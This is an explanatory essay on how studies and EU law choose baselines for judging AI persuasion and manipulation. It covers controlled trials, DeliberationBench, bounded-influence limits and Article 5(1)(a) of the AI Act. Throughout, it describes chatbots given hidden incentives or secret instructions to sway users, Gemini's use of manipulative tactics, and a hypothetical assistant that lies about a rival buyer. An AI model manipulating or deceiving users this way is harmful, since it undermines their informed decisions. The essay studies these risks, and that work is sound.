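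Different controls also make trials hard to compare. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with that group, people who had a persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. In the Google DeepMind trial, 40 per cent signed after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 34 per cent after reading the cards, a gap of about 7 points. The smaller gap doesn't show that Gemini was the weaker persuader, because the cards may have won some signatures themselves. The tasks also differed, since one set of petitions was real and required a name and email address, while the other was anonymous and came from invented organisations.

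A neutral control does not always give the larger effect. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under some future policy, such as waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut training grants. One control group read an expert-written story on the same issue. The other used the same AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects on policy attitudes are in standard deviations.

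| Issue | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

As expected, the effect in the satellite results is smaller when measured against the persuasive text. For science funding, it is larger. Taken literally, people who read about a girl cured of cancer ended up slightly less keen on funding science than people who had written about celebrities, though the gap is small enough to be chance. But Ashkinaze and colleagues would have reported that their system increased support for science funding if they had used only the first control group, and no significant effect if they had used only the second.

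### People as the control

The control group can also talk to a human persuader. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) included members of the public, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Another group had a neutral chat with an AI, so the trial gives two effects, in percentage points, for each kind of persuader.

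| Human persuaders | Humans compared with neutral chat | AI compared with these humans |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each row adds up to about 12.9 points, the AI's total effect. The AI's lead over people falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom, although it is equally persuasive throughout. Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) also found that AI could be more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed, but such a result always depends on whom the researchers recruit.

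The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed in a second study, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A human control is useful for predicting what would happen if a campaign replaced its volunteers with chatbots, but it is a poor test of whether a chatbot is harmless. An AI that only matched the elite debaters would score zero on this comparison while still moving opinions by eight points. The comparison also measures the AI against people skilled at winning arguments, rather than against good influence such as the discussion in a deliberative poll.

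### What the control adds to before-and-after scores

Most of these trials ask for people's views before and after the conversation. The difference is a starting-preference measure, so it includes changes that the chatbot did not cause, like those in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study. If Ines rates a fund at 49 and then at 51, her change counts as a flip in the Google DeepMind trial, though she may only have been a little less careful the second time.

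The control group shows how much of this change to expect anyway. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect = (after − before, chatbot group) − (after − before, control group)

Anything that moves both groups equally, including second thoughts, boredom and being asked twice, cancels out when the groups are compared. Random assignment also means that the groups start with similar views on average, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare final scores directly in the 2025 experiments. They used starting scores only to make the estimates more precise. Influence is measured against the control group, but the starting score is still needed to identify who flipped or to tell a chatbot which side to argue against.

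Slanted cards have an advantage as a control. People who have just heard a one-sided case may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. If the control group has only had a neutral chat about the weather, it has nothing to guess from, so some of the difference between the groups could come from politeness. When both groups have heard a one-sided case, more of that politeness cancels out. Ashkinaze and colleagues included the expert's story for this reason.

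Some researchers use the before-and-after change itself as the outcome. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden incentive, such as making the person more dependent on it. The main outcome was the size of each person's change in belief, whatever its direction. Because this measure ignores direction, random variation in people's answers can only increase it. For example, if one person goes from 48 to 55 and another from 55 to 48, the average change is 7, although their average opinion has not moved.

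Shen and colleagues used the measure to check whether existing methods for detecting manipulative language also predict how much people change their minds, and found that they do not. Random variation in people's answers would make any such link harder to find. Their trial included chatbots with no hidden incentive, so comparing the groups could show how much the incentive added, which can't be determined from the size of the change alone.

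### The same chatbot without the instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The control group kept the unmodified chatbot. This is a default-policy baseline because it matches what users of a popular chatbot would have had if a company had not secretly altered it to promote a policy.

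The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the trial, some of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations compared with people who chatted about autumn instead, about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. Measured by the share of people who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

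The controls do not explain this gap, because neither involved any persuasion about basic income. The gap exists partly because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. But even among those who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A few sentences in a conversation about something else have much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

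This control also hides some effects. When basic income came up less often than they had hoped, Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested questions about money to every group's app. The 0.034 is the effect of the secret instruction alone, so it excludes any influence these additions had on opinions and any the unmodified chatbot has on its users' politics.

### How Google used the cards in its safety report

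Google had already used an earlier version of the card trial to help decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK that compared a set of flashcards with a chatbot told to persuade and given manipulative tactics. The study tested both Gemini 3 Pro and the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models outperformed the flashcards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other, although Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often.

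Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to additional severe harm. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation among the risks of misuse.

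The word "additional" in the definition is a good reason to compare a model with existing means of persuasion. If a leaflet would do as much damage, releasing the model adds little. But the definition also requires that the model change beliefs *substantially*, and that depends on its total effect, which a trial can't measure without a group that receives no persuasion. A determined propagandist could also produce something better than six short cards, so comparing the model with them may overstate what it adds.

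Comparing a new model with the previous one is riskier as a safety test, because each model could be slightly more persuasive than the last without the difference ever being significant in a study of a few hundred people. These small increases could add up, as with the monthly limit on Ines's app. The company would detect this drift if it kept testing new models against the same cards.

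## Good human influence as the standard: deliberation and tutoring

A normative baseline uses a process that people recommend for forming opinions. The flashcards in the Google DeepMind trial made a useful comparison, but nobody would recommend six slanted cards for this purpose. Under a normative baseline, a chatbot may change Ines's mind about a wealth tax if it does so in much the same way as a fair discussion would have.

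Supporters of this approach think "no influence" is the wrong goal. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, warn that a model rewarded for keeping users' views the same might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

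### What a deliberative poll is

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public and send the participants balanced briefing materials. They then meet, traditionally for a weekend, to discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and to question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.

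According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, more than 150 of these polls have been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. The lab interprets such shifts as showing the conclusions the public would reach if people could become better informed and more engaged. Like the no-AI baseline, this is a counterfactual, but it describes a better-informed public instead of an undisturbed one.

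### How DeliberationBench works

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared changes in people's views after they talked to a language model with changes in four deliberative polls.

| Poll | US participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and alternative energy |
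| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting and how easy voting should be |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from these polls, grouped into 12 topics. One would tax the wealth of the richest taxpayers every year, and another would encourage new nuclear plants. More than half of the proposals are about chatbots, including one on whether they should offer friendly companionship but not romance.

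The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through the online platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, chatted about travel.

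Unlike most persuasion trials, *DeliberationBench* gave the models no side to argue for. Its supplement shows that the only standing instruction in the topic conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Participants read that they could use the chatbot as a discussion partner to explore their own views. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

For each proposal *j*, the comparison uses two numbers:

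- Lⱼ = average rating after talking to the model − average rating before
- Dⱼ = average rating after deliberating − average rating before

If models influence people much as deliberation does, proposals that gained support in the polls should also tend to gain support after the conversations.

### What the comparison found

The association between L and D was statistically significant for the proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). About 44 per cent of participants who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views.

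The travel group showed no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic produced the match, rather than using a chatbot or thinking about the issue alone. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The travel group's averages were also noisier because it had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group.

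The six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed talking with some much more than others and rated GPT-5 poorly on most measures. Hewitt and colleagues find the similarity somewhat reassuring. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. For now, the benchmark is better suited to checking models as a group than to choosing between them.

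One difference from the polls was that people's ratings spread further apart after the AI conversations. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on US policy and 0.10 on chatbots, whereas deliberation in the polls had reduced it by 0.13 points. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

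The contrast may be smaller than it appears. The increase in spread was not significantly greater than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Opinions can also converge without deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared deliberators with people who only completed the two surveys. In the 2023 Meta forum, the variance of opinions on a question typically fell by 9.3 per cent among deliberators and by 5.8 per cent among those who only completed the surveys.

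### What a matching direction can hide

A correlation between L and D doesn't show whether the individual shifts match in size or even direction. Suppose deliberation changed the average ratings of three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changed them by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation would be perfect, even though the chatbot tripled one shift and reversed another. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating any large difference on a single proposal, especially if it would benefit the company that made the model.

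They also advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty arguments or presenting only one side. It could also do better than the poll by supplying information that the participants never had. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a perfect correlation is not the ideal, but a correlation of zero or below is cause for concern. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models leave people with true beliefs and represent different viewpoints fairly.

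Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that all their data come from the United States, and that deliberative polling reflects Western liberal ideas about good influence that other traditions may not share. Polls go out of date too. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to simulate users and run human trials only when a simulation gives an unusual result. But simulated users may behave differently from people. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, groups of language models moved further apart as they deliberated, while human groups moved closer together. The same problem may not arise in the planned simulations, because users would talk to a chatbot instead of to each other and the researchers intend to check the simulations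 against human data.

### Bounded influence and the human tutor

DeliberationBench measures influence, whereas Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on it, which they call bounded influence. The limit applies to Δ(t), the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a reference policy π₀. The designer may use the system only if

Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every *t*, and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

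Here δₘₐₓ is the cap at each time and B is the total budget. The right measure of distance depends on how the designer represents preferences. If they are represented as a list of numbers, it can be straight-line distance. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, the designer can compare the choices people would make in the same situation.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits distance. An app that moves Ines four points from the reference breaks a cap of three whether it takes a year or a single night. To limit speed, the designer would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one step to the next. The budget adds up the gap at every step, so a change uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. A stepwise penalty counts a lasting change only once.

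The formula works with any reference policy. Kanwal and Tran think that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. They don't argue for this at length, but their review of research on preferences gives a reason for it. Thinkers from Aristotle to modern democratic theorists have held that part of education's purpose is to shape values such as fairness and tolerance, so good teaching would look like excessive influence if the baseline were no lessons at all.

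Suppose Ines's interest in statistics, on a scale from 0 to 10, would develop as follows.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human tutor | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| AI tutor | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose the cap on each gap is 2 and the budget for their sum is 4. If the reference is no lessons, the AI tutor's gaps are 0, 2, 4 and 5. The last two exceed the cap, and the sum of 11 exceeds the budget. If the reference is the human tutor, the gaps are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the AI tutor passes. A program so dull that Ines's interest stayed at 2 would have no gaps against no lessons, but it would fail against the human tutor, with gaps of 0, 2, 3 and 4. A program that has no effect can therefore break the rule when the baseline is normative.

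An AI tutor can also exceed the cap by doing better than the reference. Raising Ines's interest to 9 by the fourth week would exceed it just as putting her off the subject would, because the cap limits distance from the reference in either direction. The result also depends on which human tutor the designer has in mind. An inspiring teacher and one who drills pupils for the exam would leave Ines with very different levels of interest. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of π₀ open, as a decision that involves both factual assumptions and value judgements.

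A human tutor has one practical advantage over several other baselines, which is that researchers can randomly assign some students to human tutors and measure what happens. They could not recruit the all-knowing user that Carroll and colleagues had in mind when they settled for a random feed.

### When undisturbed preferences are harmful

The case for a normative baseline is clearest when people would have harmful preferences without the system. Suppose a man is addicted to gambling and would stay addicted without AI. An assistant that helps him lose interest moves his preferences away from his no-AI baseline. An assistant that draws a non-gambler into the habit could move her preferences just as far from hers, so a limit on that distance would treat the two assistants alike.

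Kanwal and Tran argue that when people's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, intervention may be necessary to preserve their agency. They point out that public health programmes already try to change preferences formed through addiction or misinformation.

Discrimination can also lower people's hopes. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey) describes these as preferences formed in response to circumstances, typically when people scale back their desires to fit what seems possible. A woman in a town where no firm hires female engineers may never want to become an engineer. Under the no-AI baseline, an AI careers adviser influences her if it tells her about apprenticeships elsewhere and she becomes interested, but not if it recommends only the jobs she already expected to do.

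Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, including some that women have about their own lives. One worry is that this view is paternalistic. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, discusses the objection that preferences that seem adaptive may express a different culture's idea of a good life, or be a sensible response to bad conditions. The woman in the example may know all about engineering and have decided not to spend years training for a job that no local firm will give her. Khader thinks a theory of adaptive preferences must take the risk of misjudging such choices seriously, pay attention to the barriers people face and assume that people generally want to flourish.

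Nussbaum's answer is to aim for capability, meaning a real opportunity to do something, whether or not the person takes it. By that standard, the careers adviser should make sure the woman knows about the apprenticeships and could apply, but need not make her want one. This reduces the paternalism without removing it. Nussbaum acknowledges that her idea of choice is itself normative and involves more critical reasoning than many people use.

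A gambler who wants to stop is an easier case because he already has his own reason to change. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate limit on conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments. An assistant could help the gambler reduce that conflict without anyone else deciding what is good for him. This limit doesn't help with the case of the woman who has never considered engineering, since none of her existing wants conflict.

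### Who decides which process is good?

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page presents the 2022 poll as a way to learn what Americans would think about electoral reform "under good conditions", but somebody has to decide which conditions are good. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on whether a discussion was fair, so a benchmark based on a process does not require agreement about where opinions should end up. They add that talking to people who may disagree is not clearly associated with any political side.

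But the organisers still decide what goes into the briefing, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. The 2023 forum on chatbots, which supplied more than half of the benchmark's proposals, was a collaboration with Meta, which made one of the six models tested. Nothing in either paper suggests that Meta biased the discussions, but it had an interest in the answers and helped run the process that now serves as the standard.

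Accepting a process also means accepting results that one may not like. In a 2007 deliberative poll on the Roma in Sofia, the share of participants who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent. But the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60 to 69 per cent. In a benchmark built on that poll, a chatbot would score well for producing both changes. A defender could say, perhaps rightly, that participants had learned how bad living conditions were, but the defender would then be judging the result by something other than the process.

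A better defence is that every baseline requires a choice. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide that serving news counted as doing nothing. Organisers of deliberative polls publish their briefing materials, so critics can at least see, and object to, what participants read.

### An average is not a person

Even if everyone accepts the process, its average result may be wrong for Ines. Deliberation might raise average support for nuclear power by half a point but turn her against it. A chatbot that moved every user up by half a point would match the poll's average, but it would make some people more supportive when deliberation would have made them less so.

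Goyal and colleagues measured how often people change places. For each question, they considered every pair of participants and calculated

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

where "order" means which of the two supports the proposal more. If everyone moves up by half a point, nobody changes places and τ is 1. In the 2023 Meta forum, the median τ was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for those who only completed the surveys. That means that roughly 34 per cent of pairs were in the opposite order after deliberation, compared with 31 per cent without it. Deliberation did reshuffle people, but only slightly more than asking them twice did. With this much movement in individual answers, the average shift is a poor guide to what any one person would have concluded.

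The outcome may also depend on who else is in the group. In a separate event with 617 participants from US colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate what people said in 116 small groups, scoring each statement from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favour). A group whose average score was one point higher tended to move 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0-to-10 opinion scale. Among participants who had said nothing on a proposal, the shift was about 1.2 points. The discussion may not have caused these shifts, since people may have formed their views from the briefing and then voiced them. But if it did, Ines has no single "deliberated opinion", because she might have reached different opinions in different groups.

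The link was stronger in groups whose members gave more support for their points, which fits the idea that deliberation works through reasons. However, examples and anecdotes counted as support in the ratings, and a vivid anecdote can mislead people as easily as inform them.

Kroner Dale and colleagues concede that they have to assume another random sample's views would not have changed very differently. Averaging over many groups makes that assumption more reasonable for the public as a whole, and the benchmark is meant for judging a model's overall influence, not its effect on one user. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the match with the polls held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. This makes it less likely that opposite effects on different kinds of people cancel out in the overall average, but we still can't tell from it whether a particular conversation was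 good for Ines.

One could judge that by asking her. Kanwal and Tran also propose reflective endorsement, a condition that limits how dissatisfied a person may be when she looks back on what happened with her final preferences. By itself, this would let a system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then rely on his approval. Unambiguous desirability prevents that by giving every version of the person a veto, but it risks allowing almost nothing. Kanwal and Tran instead combine Ines's final judgement with the limit on influence, so a system cannot win her approval by moving her far from the reference.

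## The EU test: a decision the person would not otherwise have taken

European Union law also contains a baseline for influence. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some forms of manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the system causes people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but the Act does not define "otherwise".

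### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Suppose Ines is looking at used cars with an AI shopping assistant. It tells her that another buyer is about to take a €12,000 car, which is untrue. She buys the car on credit that evening and later falls behind on the loan. To find that the assistant broke Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to establish five things:

- *Technique*: the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
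- *Material distortion*: the techniques had the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- *Impairment*: they did so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- *Decision*: this caused people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- *Harm*: the result was significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to be.

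The European Commission interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025). It groups them into fewer conditions but also requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, counts that link as a separate condition in its series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

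A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example by showing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information, such as the invented buyer. Nobody has to have planned the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give it better feedback when it uses them. A system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories because this brings more reward could therefore meet this condition even if its makers never wanted it to convert him.

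"Appreciably" and "materially" exclude minor effects. To make an informed decision, the person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. This condition can distinguish some cases that a baseline can't. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It may well lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, but the Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob and Diana had identical numbers and differed only in the story, which a regulator can take into account.

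### Without the technique, or without the system?

The European Commission describes the "otherwise" in three ways in its guidelines. When explaining manipulative techniques, it refers to decisions people would not normally have made if they had not been subjected to those techniques. When explaining deception, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened if people had not encountered the AI system or its deceptive content. When distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, it refers to decisions people might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them.

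These are different baselines. Removing only the technique gives a default-policy baseline, which is the same assistant without the lie. Velez and colleagues used this kind of baseline, with a control group that kept the unmodified chatbot. Removing the whole system gives the no-AI baseline. Full awareness is closer to a normative baseline, because it describes better conditions for deciding rather than only removing something.

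The choice can reverse the verdict on the shopping assistant. In the table, two versions of Ines hear the same lie and buy the same car.

| | Without the lie | Without the assistant | Knowing that it is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had no plans to buy a car, but the assistant found one she liked | Buys it the next day | Doesn't buy it | Walks away, annoyed |
| She had already chosen the car, but the assistant's loan comparison would have put her off if she had taken the time to read it | Doesn't buy it | Buys it | Doesn't buy it |

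If "otherwise" means without the assistant, then the assistant caused the purchase when Ines had no plans to buy, even though its lie only hurried her. It did not cause the purchase when she had already chosen the car, even though she went ahead only because of the lie. If "otherwise" means without the lie, both answers are reversed, which seems better. The assistant should not be blamed for finding a car she liked, and its lie should not be excused because she would have made the same mistake without the assistant.

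The Act's wording also favours a baseline that removes the technique. The technique must impair people's ability to decide, "thereby" causing the decision, so it isn't enough that the decision would not have happened without the system. Asking what people would have decided if they had been fully aware of the technique can't be the whole test either. Recital 29, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and telling people about those might change nothing.

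Even so, "without the technique" doesn't specify what the assistant would have done instead of lying, so someone has to decide. The assistant could have said nothing about other buyers, or volunteered that nobody else had asked about the car for a month. Ines might buy the car in the first case but not in the second. Researchers face the same problem when they choose what a control group should read.

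### The average consumer

The wording comes from consumer law. *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, says that a business materially distorts a consumer's behaviour if it appreciably impairs his ability to make an informed choice and he therefore makes "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no such phrase. As quoted by Franklin and colleagues, it banned subliminal techniques used to distort behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The European Parliament proposed adding the phrase in June 2023. The final Act applies it to all decisions, not just commercial ones, but adds a threshold of significant harm that the directive lacks.

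The directive allows some practices that change what people buy. Under its recitals, product placement and special offers can legitimately influence consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. An honest advertisement can easily lead to a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. The counterfactual shows that an influence made a difference, and the impairment condition helps to decide whether the law forbids that kind of influence.

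In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice read "transactional decision" broadly, to cover any decision directly related to whether to buy a product. If judges read "decision" as broadly in the AI Act, Ines's choice to sign that evening instead of waiting until the next day might count. Removing the lie would then change a decision in both rows of the table. But in the first row she would have bought the car the next day anyway, so it would be hard to blame her debt on the lie.

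The directive's standard is the average consumer, or the average member of a group if the practice targets one. The European Commission wants authorities to apply a similar standard to the AI Act. In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Nobody has to prove that any consumer changed their decision, only that the practice was likely to have this effect. Courts and authorities use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react.

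Under the average-consumer test, an authority needs only to judge whether an invented rival would be likely to rush a typical buyer into a decision. It doesn't need to know Ines's plans, her mood that evening or whether she would have read the loan comparison, as it would if it had to work out what she herself would have done. The answer is the same for both versions of Ines, and the seller can't defend itself by arguing that she would have bought the car anyway.

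The average-consumer standard also differs from the average effect that researchers measure in a trial. Suppose a trick changes the decision of one person in 20 and has no effect on the others. A large trial would detect it, and among a million users it would change 50,000 decisions. A judge might still find that a reasonably careful person would not fall for it.

The standard does not assume perfect rationality, though. The European Commission cites the 2024 judgment in *Compass Banca*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

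Personalisation is a bigger problem, because an AI system can give every user a different message. An assistant might use the invented buyer only on people whose messages suggest that they panic under pressure. The European Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals where the average is hard to assess or of little use. Considering individuals brings back some of the difficulty of reconstructing one person's counterfactual. But the authority has to judge whether the system was capable of undermining that person's autonomy, which is easier than judging what she would otherwise have done.

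### When the system changes the preferences first

A test about decisions works best when the decision comes soon after the technique, so it works badly when a system changes what a person wants and she acts on that change much later.

Suppose that in January Ines would never risk her savings on speculative trading. Over the year, a finance app shows her misleading stories about ordinary people who got rich, until she enjoys the risk for its own sake. In December she puts her savings into a speculative fund and loses most of them. The app shows her no misleading stories that day, and she has read the warnings.

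All three readings of "otherwise" can miss the influence here, because they start with Ines as she is in December, when she already wants to take the risk. The December conversation contains no technique to remove. Without the app that morning, she would have bought the fund elsewhere. If someone had explained how the app had changed her, she might have said she was glad it had. A stepwise baseline can miss the influence for the same reason, as can experiments that remove a ranking algorithm after years of use.

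The comparison could start in January instead. Without a year of misleading stories, she would have kept her savings in the bank. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) does not rule this out, because it does not specify when the counterfactual begins. But the authority would have to show that the stories, and not her friends or a rising stock market, made her more willing to take risks. The European Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. Each story may also have had too small an effect to count as appreciable impairment, and by December her ability to decide may not look impaired at all. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

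*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, criticised the draft's focus on behaviour. It argued that distorting preferences may harmfully change behaviour much later, so a system could escape the law if it had no immediate effect on what people do. It proposed an explicit ban on AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences. The final Act still refers only to behaviour.

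Under that proposal, an authority would not have to wait for Ines to lose her savings, but it would still need a baseline to show that the app had distorted her preferences. The word "purposefully" could also exclude systems that change preferences as a side effect, like the recommenders in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, whereas the present ban covers unintended effects. Franklin and colleagues offer another way to judge a preference change, based on how it happens. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that subliminal preference change is wrong because it interferes with autonomy. On this account, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but induced addiction is not.

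The European Commission's guidelines partly address the criticism. The Commission's account of impairment includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. It also says that the ban applies regardless of when the harm appears, that psychological harm can build up over time and that authorities should consider the cumulative effect of many actions. One of its examples is a companion app that influences users' feelings, dispositions and opinions until they depend on it emotionally. These passages make it easier to count slow harm, but they do not set a starting point for the comparison.

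The Commission's definition of an informed decision may be more useful. If an informed decision requires people to understand how the system may affect their behaviour, Ines could have read every warning about the fund and still been uninformed in December, because she did not know that the app had been building up her appetite for risk. This argument would not apply if the app had told her what it was doing and she had kept using it.

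*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a different criticism. It argues that language models can mislead people with accurate statements, and that the ban misses this because it covers only intentional manipulation that causes significant harm. The European Commission disagrees about intention, which it considers sufficient but not necessary, and it cites consumer case law in which accurate information was misleading because of how it was presented. The objection about harm is stronger. The Commission counts the number of people affected when assessing severity, but also says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case. A chatbot that slightly misled millions of people could therefore fall outside the ban.

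### The law in December 2026

The manipulation ban in Article 5, point (a), has not changed since it took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, did not amend it, but added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on such "nudification" took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

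About a year after the original prohibitions took effect, FPF reported that no authority had announced any action under them, and no manipulation case appears to have followed by early December 2026. No judgment has yet settled what "otherwise" means. The European Commission's guidelines cannot settle it because they are not binding, and the Commission said when it announced them that authoritative interpretation was a matter for the Court of Justice.

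The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 consumer law directive behind the test with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's general rule against unfair practices and add rules on addictive design, unfair personalisation and dark patterns (interfaces that steer people into choices they may not want). *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, counts nearly 20 new obligations, most of them fairly specific.

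Specific rules could avoid some of the difficulty with slow preference change. If a law banned false claims about other buyers, or a particular addictive feature, an authority would only have to show that the app used the banned practice, not what Ines would have wanted without it. But the Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but leaves open whether it would protect consumers well from AI agents and personalised prices.

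## One user, several baselines: where the verdicts conflict

Each case so far used only some of the baselines, and used them on different people. A small model with invented numbers makes it possible to apply most of them to one person. In the model, Ines's liking for cooking videos is a number from 0 to 100 that starts at 60 in January. Her friends' liking is 20. Each month, hers moves a tenth of the way towards theirs. If she uses an app, it also moves a tenth of the way from its current value towards the percentage of cooking videos in her feed. Writing *L* for her liking and *s* for that percentage,

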